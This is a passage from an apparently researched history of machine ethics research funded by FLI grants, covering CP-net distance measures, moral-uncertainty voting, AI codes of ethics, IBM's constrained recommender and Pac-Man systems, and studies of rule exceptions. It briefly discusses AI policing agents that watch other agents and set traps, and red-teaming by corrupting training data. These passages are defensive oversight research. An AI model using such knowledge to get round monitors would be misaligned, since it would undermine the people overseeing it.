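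The third component is hard to train. To learn when to trust an estimate, it needs feedback about which decisions were right, and moral theories disagree about that. In the footbridge case, someone who thinks pushing is murder and someone who thinks it is a duty would train it in opposite directions. Brain research can show how people reach a verdict, but not whether the verdict is correct. Greene and colleagues offered the design only as one example of a strategy.

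Their paper reaches a similar idea through Aristotle, in a passage presumably by Tasioulas. The law shows that people can write down much of ordinary morality as rules, but rules fail in two ways. Following a rule can lead to an unacceptable result, as it would if a care robot that must never enter a bedroom without permission heard a patient collapse behind the door. Or the rules may not cover the case, as when a patient asks the robot to keep a secret from her daughter and nobody thought to write a rule about secrets.

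Aristotle answered that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the rules in such cases. Russell and colleagues had cited the same feature of law as a reason to doubt that explicit preferences would work across broad domains. Greene and colleagues instead treated equity as something to build into machines once researchers had a clearer account of it.

This fits poorly with hard constraints. A basic rule guarantees nothing if a machine may set it aside whenever the result seems unacceptable. But a machine that may never set the rule aside must follow it even when the result seems unacceptable, as when it stays outside the bedroom door. The team could have allowed corrections only to soft constraints, but then someone would have to know in advance which rules will never need correcting.

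### Moral rankings and how far people are from them

In her talk at MIRI, Rossi described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and gives a possibly incomplete ranking of actions. Preferences also rank actions, so she asked whether one could merge the two rankings into "moral preferences", in which preferences would count only where they were consistent with morality.

Merging a moral ranking with a person's preferences can produce a circular ranking with no best option. Suppose the moral ranking puts telling a friend the truth above lying, but does not rank changing the subject. The person would rather lie than change the subject, and would rather change the subject than tell the truth. If the merged ranking keeps the moral order and uses these preferences to fill the gaps, telling the truth is better than lying, lying is better than changing the subject, and changing the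 subject is better than telling the truth. Rossi listed the properties that a merged ranking should have as an open question.

She also took up an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judging preferences themselves. A moral code would then be a ranking of preference rankings, from better to worse. Rossi proposed to order them by their distance from an ethical ranking, so that a person's preferences are worse the further they are from it. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable called the ethical ranking a "moral CP-net" and noted that researchers had not yet adequately explored such distances.

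Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018). Nicholas Mattei was a researcher at IBM, where Rossi now also worked. The paper starts from the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. For example, the rankings a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c disagree about two of the six pairs (a and b, c and d). Dividing by the total number of pairs gives a distance of 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings have a distance of 0 and exactly reversed ones a distance of 1.

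CP-nets can leave pairs unranked, so the researchers added a penalty for pairs that only one of the two nets ranks. In their experiments, such a pair counted as half a disagreement.

The trouble is the number of pairs. Nine yes-or-no features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs, and the researchers proved that no fast method can compute the exact distance in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore designed two approximations that work directly from the statements in the nets. The more accurate one requires that both nets fit a common order of features, in which each preference depends only on features that come earlier. Each statement on which the nets differ then adds this many reversed pairs:

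2^(f + m − 1 − k)

Here m is the number of features, f is the number of features that come after the one in the statement, and k is the number of features the preference depends on. The distance is the sum divided by the total number of pairs.

The driving example has two features, road and speed, and six pairs. One driver agrees with the ethical ranking except that he likes to drive fast on country roads too. His preference about speed depends on one feature, the road, and no feature comes after speed. The difference therefore reverses 2^(0 + 2 − 1 − 1) = 1 pair, and his distance is 1/6. Another driver agrees about speed on both kinds of road but prefers country roads to highways. Her difference reverses 2^(1 + 2 − 1 − 0) = 4 pairs, so her distance is 4/6.

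So the measure puts the careful driver four times as far from the ethical ranking as the one who would speed down a country lane. It gives more weight to differences about early features, but the dependencies between preferences, not the moral stakes, determine which features come early. The plain Kendall distance has a related flaw, since it counts swapping the two best options as much as swapping the two worst, although only the first swap changes what a person would choose.

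### How well the distance measures worked

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues lacked data from real people, so they tested their approximations on randomly generated CP-nets, 1,000 for each number of features from two to nine. With nine features, computing the exact distance between two nets took about 33 seconds, while the approximations took 0.027 seconds.

The approximations were also fairly accurate. When the researchers tested which of two nets was closer to a third, the better approximation contradicted the exact distance about 9% of the time and the other about 13%. They reported an average error of at most 10% in the distances, but the formula printed in the paper allows overestimates and underestimates to cancel out, so typical errors may be larger.

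They also connected the measure to group decisions. They proved that when a group votes on one feature at a time, such as first on the road and then on the speed for that road, the result is the one it would get if all its members shared the set of preferences that differs least from their real ones. The theorem gives a reason to regard such a vote as a compromise. However, it does not involve an ethical ranking, and a group voting this way could still agree on something wrong.

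Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable returned to ethics in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, also from 2018. Their procedure represents ethical principles as a CP-net and uses the distance to check whether a person's preferences are close enough to it. In their experiments, following the principles did not make decisions much worse by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging evidence that ethical machines can still be useful, but the experiments didn't test whether the decisions became morally better. If the check accepted distances up to 0.2, it would accept the driver who speeds on country roads, whose distance is 1/6, and reject the careful driver.

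*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network, developed by the same four researchers, that estimates the distance between two CP-nets. This was somewhat surprising, because Loreggia, Rossi and Venable had argued for explicit models partly because a trained network may be unable to explain its moral verdicts. People could still inspect the ethical ranking, though, and only the comparison would be opaque.

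The distance work was the part of the plan that led to working algorithms. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* does not mention the grant, but the project's future directions in Rossi's January 2017 progress slides, published by the Future of Life Institute, include treating morality as a distance between preference orderings. There is no sign that the team built the conflict resolution engine, a solver with limits on ethical risk, or a general method of fusion for groups. The team had also promised to develop ways for machines to learn ethical principles. IBM researchers, including Rossi, later built systems that learn constraints from examples.

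### Greene on driverless cars

The project also produced an article for a much wider audience, Greene's "Our driverless dilemma", which appeared in *Science* in 2016. Several newspapers cited it, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (2016). The article explains why a good way of representing principles might not be enough, but it does not present an algorithm.

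One of its points was that carmakers have little incentive to be open about the ethics of their cars. For example, a car might have to either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. A company that promises to protect the passenger will look callous, and one that promises to save the greater number may scare off buyers, so it is safest to say as little as possible. Explicit constraints would make a car's principles easier to inspect, which a manufacturer might want to avoid.

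Greene also argued that people may think differently once cars become parts of a coordinated system. The team's slides from January 2017 show it moving toward such systems. Its two planned scenarios were self-driving cars and navigation based on data from many drivers. The team imagined a system like the navigation app Waze that would control cars instead of advising drivers. The system would have to consider the safety of the whole network and fairness between its users. If it sent most of the traffic through one neighborhood, for example, every trip could be within the permitted risk while the people living there bore nearly all the danger. The team expected to need game theory for this more than voting theory.

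The slides also mention principles that manufacturers could adopt, written close to the level of implementation rather than as philosophy. But Greene's last point was that neither current ethical theory nor common-sense intuition was good enough to guide such machines. If he was right, the missing piece was agreement on the principles themselves rather than a better language for expressing them.

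### Bogosian and moral uncertainty

One response to such disagreement is to build machines that are uncertain about morality, as Kyle Bogosian proposed in a 2017 paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The January 2017 slides name Bogosian as a Tulane undergraduate appointed to Rossi's Padua project. But the paper appeared in a special issue whose editors, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, explain in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* that it grew out of another FLI project, the Oxford computer scientist Wooldridge's grant for a code of ethics. There is no clear evidence that the Padua grant paid for Bogosian's paper. It is not among the publications on Rossi's slides, but the slides date from before it came out.

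Bogosian's idea does suit the project, because it also uses voting. The voters are moral theories instead of people, and each has as much weight as the machine's confidence that it is correct. Bogosian took this approach from the philosopher William MacAskill, who has defended a version in which a theory gives points to each option according to its rank. With three options, the best gets 2 points, the second 1 and the worst 0. An invented example has three theories:

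| Theory | Confidence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | x > y > z |
| Second | 35% | y > z > x |
| Third | 25% | z > y > x |

A machine that followed the most likely theory would choose x. Under the points system, x gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and z gets 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85. Option y wins with 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35, because it isn't ranked last under any theory.

Boddington and colleagues had several doubts about this. The method seems to depend on one moral theory being correct and each theory having some probability of being that one, an assumption many philosophers reject. People can also disagree about the probabilities, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on. Bogosian accepted that there would be some errors but saw no alternative. The editors replied that keeping a human involved in the decision is an obvious alternative. They also suspected that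 choosing between the supporters of rival theories is more a political task than a moral one.

They added that such a calculation will appeal more to consequentialists, who are used to compromise, than to people who believe in absolute prohibitions. In the example, the first theory might hold that z is a serious wrong that nothing could justify, or only that z is slightly worse than y. It ranks z last and gives it 0 points in both cases, and the other theories can still outvote that theory. Under the Padua team's plan, an absolute prohibition on z would be a hard constraint, and the machine would discard z before the vote.

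## The smaller grants and the funder's review, 2015–2018

The other five machine ethics grants produced much less research than the Duke and Padua projects. Their most substantial result was a book by the philosopher Paula Boddington, one of the three editors who had doubts about Bogosian's vote between moral theories. She wrote it for the Oxford project on a code of ethics for AI research, where she worked with Wooldridge and the philosopher Peter Millican.

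### A code of ethics for AI researchers

The Oxford team proposed to learn from codes of ethics in medicine and apply the lessons to medical AI, driverless cars and automated trading. It also planned to explore whether a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (2016), the team had organized workshops and Boddington had written two papers by the time the book came out in late 2017.

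Boddington's main argument in *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is that professional codes assume a degree of knowledge and control that AI developers often lack. A doctor knows more than a patient and has more control over the treatment, and a code of ethics limits how the doctor may use that advantage. AI developers also have a large advantage over the public, but they may be unable to explain or predict what their own systems do. Doctors often don't fully understand how a treatment works either, but medical knowledge steadily grows, and regulation protects patients in the meantime. Boddington thought some AI decisions might be impossible to explain even in principle.

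A code for AI therefore has to cover what machines do on their own, as well as how professionals behave and how their products affect people. It is also unclear who would enforce it. Medicine has bodies that decide who counts as a doctor, but Boddington called AI "a veritable ethics regulation Wild West".

She concluded that outsiders need even more say in codes for AI than in other professions' codes, because AI experts are struggling to control what they make. She wanted people with different opinions, experience and status to help write the codes, and rules specific enough for engineers to turn into practical steps. She also warned that an organization might adopt a wonderful-sounding code just to ward off criticism. She thought some forms of AI might suit a system like adaptive licensing in medicine, in which patients get a promising drug earlier than usual while its effects are closely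 monitored.

The team had promised only to start developing a code, and the book does not contain a finished one. The book, which FLI's grant helped pay for, also criticizes the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles for AI from a conference FLI held in January 2017. Each principle needed the approval of 90% of attendees. Boddington pointed out that people may reach such a consensus by choosing abstract words that hide their disagreements, and that the principles on research left out the public.

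Boddington also argued against a central hope of machine ethics, that machines could make ethical judgments themselves in new situations, without immediate human oversight. She did not object to making machines safe or keeping their behavior consistent with ethical values. For Kant and virtue ethicists, acting morally includes judging for yourself and acting for the right reasons, so you cannot hand a moral decision to anyone else. Boddington compared doing so to the excuse "I was only following orders".

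A consequentialist could in principle hand the decision to a machine, because only the outcome matters. But people would still have to check the machine's answer by their own standards. Boddington wrote that if an app told us wife-beating was ethical, we should not accept it. She thought it might be more useful to program machines only to prevent appalling consequences, but people would disagree about what those are. For example, some might see mass unemployment caused by AI as a catastrophe and others as a liberation.

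This is a good argument against letting a machine settle our moral questions, but it is less convincing against a machine like EthEl, which applies a rule its designers have already examined. The Duke team's plan also leaves the final decision to people.

### Planning software that avoids harm

Daniel Weld had worked on harm avoidance two decades before his grant. In 1994, he and Oren Etzioni published a paper calling for a "first law of robotics" for software agents, after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They extended a planning program so that users could forbid it from disturbing some conditions and let it disturb others only if it restored them before it finished.

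Suppose a user asks such a program to free up disk space. The quickest plan may be to delete the user's files, but a rule against deleting anything without a backup would block that plan. A rule that files must end up where they started would still let the program move them while it worked. These rules protect the user only from harms that someone has thought to list.

Weld's 2015 proposal was more ambitious. He wanted to give machines social norms that they would not knowingly violate, even when they learned from experience or were unsure what their actions would cause. This would require better methods of planning and learning, and better ways to connect the words in a norm to what a machine perceives, so that a machine with a rule against hurting dogs could recognize a dog.

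Kumar's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (2016) is mostly about explaining the decisions of machine learning systems and finding their confident mistakes, which Weld called "unknown unknowns". For example, a program trained only on brown and black dogs may classify a white dog as something else with such high confidence that it does not refer the case to a person. Weld's team was developing techniques to find such errors. He also wanted to build a system that would analyze another system, such as a doctor's diagnostic software, and learn where it was likely to fail.

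This work is relevant to the proposal. A delivery robot with a rule against hitting dogs could hit a white dog without knowingly violating the rule if it did not recognize the animal as a dog. Norms of the kind Weld proposed would therefore protect people only as far as the machine understood what it was doing, and finding its blind spots would make the norms more useful.

Weld also suggested that machines should get human approval before carrying out plans that use actions they have rarely seen people take. A system could carry out plans made up of familiar actions without asking, and over time it would learn which other actions need approval. Nobody would have to write down the norms, but the system would be treating unfamiliarity as a sign of harm. It might ask about a harmless shortcut and go ahead with something harmful that people often do, such as speeding.

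There is little sign of the promised methods for ethical planning. Kumar lists one article by Weld, for the news site GeekWire, and no papers, and the publication list in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* has no papers from Weld's grant. Both lists date from early in a program that funded projects for up to three years, so they could not include later work.

### AI police and moral concepts

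Adrian Weller promised that within a year he would survey the literature on AI agents that police other agents, build simple models and look for preliminary results about possible guarantees. The policing agents would report "unusual or undesirable activity" and might set traps for agents that misbehave. Weller also planned to consider whether the policing agents should be allowed to act against offenders.

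An agent can learn what is unusual by watching, but it needs some moral standard to recognize what is undesirable. Even with a good standard, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 action in 10,000 is bad, and that a policing agent reports 99% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. Out of a million actions, it will report 99 bad ones and 9,999 good ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the reports, but not if the policing agent shuts down every agent it suspects.

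Kumar's *AI Researcher Adrian Weller* (2016) lists two workshops and no papers, and FLI's publication list for 2016 includes no papers from this grant. One of the workshops, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, took place at a major machine learning conference in June 2016. Its topics included attacks on training data and ways to guarantee that a system's learned behavior meets a specification. Participants also discussed using a "red team" to test a system by deliberately corrupting its data. This is a little like Weller's traps, but the published summary does not mention AI police.

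Kaj Sotala planned to review the literature on how people form concepts and try to teach moral concepts to deep learning systems. The abstract of an earlier paper, which he posted under the heading *My new paper*, argues that ideas such as well-being and rights are too fuzzy to define rigorously, but that the human brain may form its concepts using a fairly small set of rules. A machine that used similar rules might arrive at similar concepts. One difficulty the abstract mentions is that human thought depends on having a body and a social life. Sotala (2015) returned to the idea in *Concept Safety* in April, shortly before FLI awarded the grant.

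The grant probably contributed to Sotala's theoretical paper *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which lists the grant's host, Theiss Research, as one of his affiliations. Sotala argues that preferences are not a good enough definition of human values. He instead draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and a "value function" estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. He suggests that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's own value function. On this view, someone who values honesty has a concept of honesty that carries a learned sense of how good or bad honest behavior is likely to be.

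This fits the part of the proposal about how reinforcement learning shapes people's concepts and values, but there is no sign of the deep learning experiments. Kumar's *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (2016) lists no results, and FLI did not include the paper in its 2016 list.

### Workshops for two fields

Wendell Wallach used his grant for three workshops, run by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, where machine ethicists met researchers working on value alignment. Conitzer, Rossi, Weld and Russell took part. In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues wrote that the AI researchers tended to feel that the ethicists made things too complicated, while the ethicists found the AI researchers' approaches somewhat naïve. Wallach had promised a special report, a journal issue and two public symposia. The project produced a draft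 final report and a public event in December 2018, and the Hastings Center's *Policy Recommendations* called for an international congress on governing AI by November 2019.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole round after about a year and a half. It had contributed mainly to help the field of AI safety grow, which is hard to measure. As a rough indication, it cited FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop figure includes those that grantees only took part in. According to FLI's annual report, the grants themselves funded 15 workshops and five academic courses.

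The review sorted many of the projects into groups:

| Number of projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it probably would not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Projects by people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, who would probably have done similar work anyway |
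| 2 | Grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, which it thought likely to be valuable |

If no project is in more than one group, this leaves eight of the 37 without a judgment. Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in most of these opinions. It also avoided naming most projects so that its rough impressions would not damage anyone's reputation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how it rated the individual machine ethics grants.

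The reviewers were not entirely independent of FLI. Daniel Dewey, who made several of the judgments, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI staff read the review before publication. Even so, the reviewers were fairly frank about how little some of the money may have changed.

About eight of the funded projects had been below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection through its adviser Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, who joined the review panel. Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that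 those four would probably not have advanced without him.

The round may also have influenced other funders. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation, or at least tried to persuade it, to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, but Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the grant competition had played any part.

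The round made Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried about proposals that were only nominally about AI safety. FLI had warned against recast research, but researchers could easily appear to comply by naming a relevant problem. They could then carry on with work they would have done anyway, without trying to solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable.

The small budgets may have made the problem worse. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Researchers with so little money would often need to combine it with other funding, and the other funder's priorities could easily shape the work. FLI also had to pay for multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

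### How many papers came from machine ethics

FLI's publication list includes 43 papers from the round for 2016. Four came from Rossi's grant, two from Wooldridge's and one from Conitzer's. On the broad definition, machine ethics grants therefore produced seven papers, or about 16%, which matches their share of the money. An eighth paper, by Erin Taylor, is about extending a model of security decisions to ethical ones, but FLI does not say which grant it came from.

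The narrow definition covers five papers, or about 12%, which is again close to its share of the money. All five came from Rossi's and Conitzer's projects. The three value-learning grants led by Russell, Evans and Christiano also produced five papers, three from Russell's grant and two from Evans's.

The count is a crude measure. FLI describes all 43 papers as peer-reviewed, but the list includes a technical report and a working paper. Greene's two-page article on driverless cars counts as much as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Russell's team presented its game between a human and a machine. The list also predates much of the machine ethics work, including Freedman's kidney algorithm, the distance measures for CP-nets and Boddington's book.

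## Combining written principles with learned behavior, 2017–2026

Much of the machine ethics research that appeared too late for FLI's 2016 list tried to combine rules with learning. Among the 2015 grantees, the Padua team favored this hybrid design, and the Duke team gradually came to favor it. However, two learning systems that Rossi later helped build at IBM contain no written moral principles.

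### What the grantees said they were building

The Padua team's 2016 plan favored combining written rules with learning. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, machines would start with a set of ethical rules and gradually learn more complex ones. (In the abstract by Greene and colleagues, "hybrid" refers to groups in which humans and machines decide together, not to this combination.) Rossi also led a project with Lirong Xia of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and its title, *Combining Learning and Reasoning for Embedding Ethical Properties* in AI group decision making, expresses the same aim.

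The Duke team described its approach as bottom-up in 2016. In 2017 it called its game theory and machine learning designs complementary, and Conitzer presented them as two approaches in a talk at AMMCS, an applied mathematics conference. The label on Freedman's kidney method changed from bottom-up to hybrid only in 2020. By 2024, three members of the team were recommending a hybrid in a book. The claim therefore describes the Duke researchers' later position more accurately than their proposal to FLI.

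### A recommender that learns its limits

Rossi was on leave from Padua and working at IBM when she and three colleagues designed a system that could follow unwritten limits. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a parent who sets up a film account for a child and marks some films as suitable and others as unsuitable. The system has to work out the parent's limits from these examples and then, without the parent there to check each recommendation, find films within those limits that the child will enjoy.

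Computer scientists call this kind of task a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the system receives some information, chooses one option and gets feedback only on that option. It has to balance trying unfamiliar options against repeating those that have worked well. A standard method called Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with little data have wide ranges, so they sometimes get the highest draw and are tried.

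The IBM system uses this method in two phases:

1. In the teaching phase, the system makes a set number of choices, and a teacher says after each one whether it was allowed. The system learns to estimate how acceptable any option is.
2. In the recommendation phase, the system gets ratings from users but hears nothing more from the teacher. For each option it draws an estimated reward and an estimated acceptability, and it picks the option with the highest combined score.

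The combined score is:

σ × reward + (1 − σ) × acceptability

The designer chooses σ. At 0 the system follows only what it learned from the teacher, and at 1 it follows only the ratings.

In an invented example, the system expects a 12-year-old to love a horror film (reward 0.9, acceptability 0.1) and to quite like a comedy (reward 0.6, acceptability 0.9). If σ is 0.25, the horror film scores 0.30 and the comedy 0.825. If σ is 0.75, the horror film scores 0.70 and the comedy 0.675, so the system recommends the horror film. The formula makes the parent's limit a soft constraint, even if the parent meant it as absolute.

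Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the system on real film ratings with made-up limits. They took 100 users and 1,000 films from a public dataset and filled in missing ratings with predictions. They then gave each user a random age, in line with census figures, and drew up a table of which genres were off limits for which of seven age groups. For each film, the system had to choose a user to recommend it to. These are the results for 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 teaching examples, where regret is the average reward lost per recommendation compared with the best possible choice:

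| Weight on ratings (σ) | Regret | Times the system broke the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |
| Comparison system with the exact rules | 0.229 | 0 |

With σ at 0.25, the system did as well as one that had the exact rules. Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 gained almost nothing and led to about 25,000 more violations. Obeying the limits sacrificed little in this test, probably because a film that was unsuitable for one of the 100 users could go to another who would like it about as much.

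Oddly, these good results come from a version that chose randomly in the teaching phase. When the system also used Thompson sampling in that phase, it broke the limits 542 times with σ at 0.25. Presumably, a system that keeps looking for allowed options learns too little about which ones are forbidden.

In a harder test, the system had to choose a low, medium or high dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is difficult to dose, for each patient in a real medical dataset. The researchers added two invented patient characteristics and a rule that anyone with both should get no warfarin, because the drug would greatly reduce their quality of life. The system earned a reward only for the correct dose, so it gave up a possible reward whenever it obeyed the rule. With σ at 0.25 and 50,000 teaching examples, it broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 trials.

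Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this a good result because the system lost about as little reward as one that knew the rule. But a hospital would be unlikely to accept a prescribing system that wrongly gave a drug to 75 patients in every 1,000. A simple filter would have avoided all such mistakes if somebody could write the rule down, so learning limits from examples makes most sense for rules that are too hard to write.

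### A Pac-Man that leaves the ghosts alone

Recommending a film is a single choice, but many machines have to plan a series of actions. Rossi and her IBM colleagues studied this problem using the video game Pac-Man. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a player that learns to win without eating ghosts, although the game rewards eating them.

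Pac-Man gets 10 points for each dot he eats and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 500 if a ghost catches him and one point for every step he takes. Two capsules make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and he can then eat them for 200 points each. In the researchers' maze, the score can't exceed 2,170 points, or 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts.

The system has three parts:

- A reward-seeking policy, which the system learns by playing the ordinary game for points.
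- A constrained policy, which it learns from 100 demonstrations by a player who avoids eating ghosts. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell's project started from, to infer the demonstrator's rewards, and then learns to play for them.
- An "orchestrator", another contextual bandit, which decides at each step which of the two policies makes the next move.

The inferred rewards contained a large penalty for eating a ghost (−0.971), a smaller one for losing the game (−0.234), and small rewards for winning (0.055) and for each dot (0.003). The constrained policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, compared with 1,676 for the reward-seeking policy.

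To train the orchestrator, the researchers gave it a mixture of both kinds of reward:

λ × constraint reward + (1 − λ) × game reward

Each term also includes the reward the system expects later in the game. A higher λ gives more weight to the demonstrator's limits. The number of ghosts eaten dropped abruptly as λ rose. The player ate many ghosts at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22.

A rough calculation explains most of this. The researchers scaled the inferred rewards to about the size of the game's own, so eating a ghost carries a penalty of about 930 points and a reward of 200. If only these immediate effects counted, eating a ghost would stop being worthwhile once λ × 930 exceeded (1 − λ) × 200, at a λ of about 0.18. The actual threshold is a little higher, presumably because of later rewards.

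With moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy while no ghost was scared, since there was then no ghost to eat, and to switch to the constrained policy as soon as Pac-Man ate a capsule. The researchers could have merged the two sets of rewards and trained a single policy, but they kept the rewards separate so that people could see which policy was active. This transparency is limited, since neither policy provides a reason for choosing a particular move.

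The demonstrations came from a program, not from people. The researchers had trained the program with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, and it made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover one clear limit from a consistent demonstrator. Real people would disagree about what good behavior looks like, a problem the researchers left for future work.

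### Whether these systems are hybrids, or moral

Both IBM papers describe their approach as bottom-up, and the moral content does come entirely from examples. The designers separate limits from rewards and set the number that weighs one against the other. Neither paper lists the FLI grant as a source of funding. However, both cite the Padua team's work on the distance between preferences and ethical principles, and Rossi and Mattei worked on both that research and the IBM papers, so the papers are linked to the grant through people and ideas.

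Other researchers later used the same game in a full hybrid of written rules and learned behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a Pac-Man player learns to pursue two competing objectives, scoring points and complying with norms. The method builds on a "normative supervisor", a program that uses formal logic to determine what the norms require. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and the player learned to act as if eating ghosts were forbidden.

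Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, doubt that the IBM player's behavior counts as moral at all. The rewards behind its constrained policy combine the penalty for eating ghosts with ordinary rewards for eating dots and winning. They argue that because the system has no separate moral standard, there is no principled basis for calling its behavior right or wrong.

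The objection has practical consequences beyond what we call the player's behavior, even if the player leaves ghosts alone as its designers wanted. Suppose human demonstrators avoided ghosts partly on principle and partly because chasing them is risky. The inferred penalty would combine both reasons, and nobody could tell from it how the player should act when chasing a ghost was safe.

### When people think a rule may be broken

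Unlike a ban on eating ghosts, most rules have obvious exceptions. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a park that bans vehicles. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but may let in drones, which can be just as disruptive. A machine might misapply the rule in these cases, though few people would.

The nine authors include Rossi, Loreggia and Mattei, who had worked together on the distance between CP-nets, and the psychologist Sydney Levine. They argue that neither of the usual designs handles exceptions well. A machine with written rules makes mistakes when a rule is too general for an unusual case, and one that learns from examples does so when an exception looks very different from its training examples. This is probably the best argument for combining the two designs.

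To find out how people handle exceptions, the researchers asked about cutting in line. They recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security checkpoint, and judged whether various people could go to the front. The 25 cases included a deli customer who had dropped his spoon, another who was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and a third who just wanted a sandwich.

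Participants also estimated how much each case would help or harm the person cutting, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They answered another question about what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line, a way of thinking that philosophers and psychologists call universalization. For example, the line would barely slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon asked for a new one, but there would be no line if everyone who wanted a sandwich went straight to the front.

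The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied gradually from case to case, so people were not following a simple rule. If they had all applied "no cutting", they would have rejected every case. If they had allowed cutting only by people who weren't after the main service, which at the deli was buying food, the cases would have split neatly into two groups. Their verdicts tracked the answer to "what if everyone did this?" more closely than any estimate of who would be better or worse off.

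According to an earlier version of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), the benefit to the person cutting in line made no difference to the verdicts. This is surprising, since one person cutting urgently needed sugar. But participants' estimates of that benefit hardly varied with the reason for cutting, so the question about benefit may have been a poor measure of need.

The researchers then extended CP-nets, the Padua team's diagrams of conditional preferences, to represent this kind of thinking. An ordinary CP-net links a situation directly to a preference. The new version, called a SEP-net (scenario, evaluation, preference), adds an evaluation between the two. In the spoon case, the scenario is the deli and the dropped spoon. The evaluation is an estimate of how much the others in line would lose and what would happen if everyone did the same. The preference is the verdict, which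 depends on those estimates. A SEP-net can also link the scenario directly to the verdict, for cases where people apply a rule without thinking about it. The airport may be such a case, because verdicts there differed significantly from those in the other two places.

This resembles the design Greene and colleagues took from brain research, which has separate components for rules and for costs and benefits. The main change is that slow thinking now includes asking what everyone could agree to, as well as calculating outcomes.

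A SEP-net predicted 78.7% of people's verdicts correctly, according to a summary by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025). According to the summary's abstract, it predicted better than standard machine learning methods, but in the results one of those methods, XGBoost, also got 78.7%. The SEP-net beat the other three, which got between 71% and 77%. It trained about five times as fast as XGBoost, but its main advantage over XGBoost is that people can read the diagram. The summary's precision and recall figures imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 58% of the time, about 20 percentage points less than the SEP-net.

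The team called its work descriptive, meaning that it shows when people think line-cutting is acceptable, which may differ from when it actually is acceptable. Before a machine could use such a model to override a rule, someone would have to decide that the exceptions people make are good ones.

Other researchers took up the same question with language models. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) used 403 people's judgments about cutting in line to test whether such models make exceptions where people do. The cases varied how long the cutter would delay the line, how badly off the cutter would be without cutting, and whether cutting defeated the purpose of the line. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends a form of contractualism, which judges actions by what the people affected could agree to, for AI systems in general. Working that out every time would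 take far too long, so a machine with limited resources would often rely on simple rules and save the harder thinking for cases that need it.

### Correcting people's judgments before using them

The Duke team dealt with bad human judgments by correcting them. As Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer explain in their 2024 book *Moral AI*, the machine first learns to predict people's moral judgments, and the designers then correct its model for ignorance, confusion and bias, three common sources of error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had called their earlier version for bioethics a hybrid.

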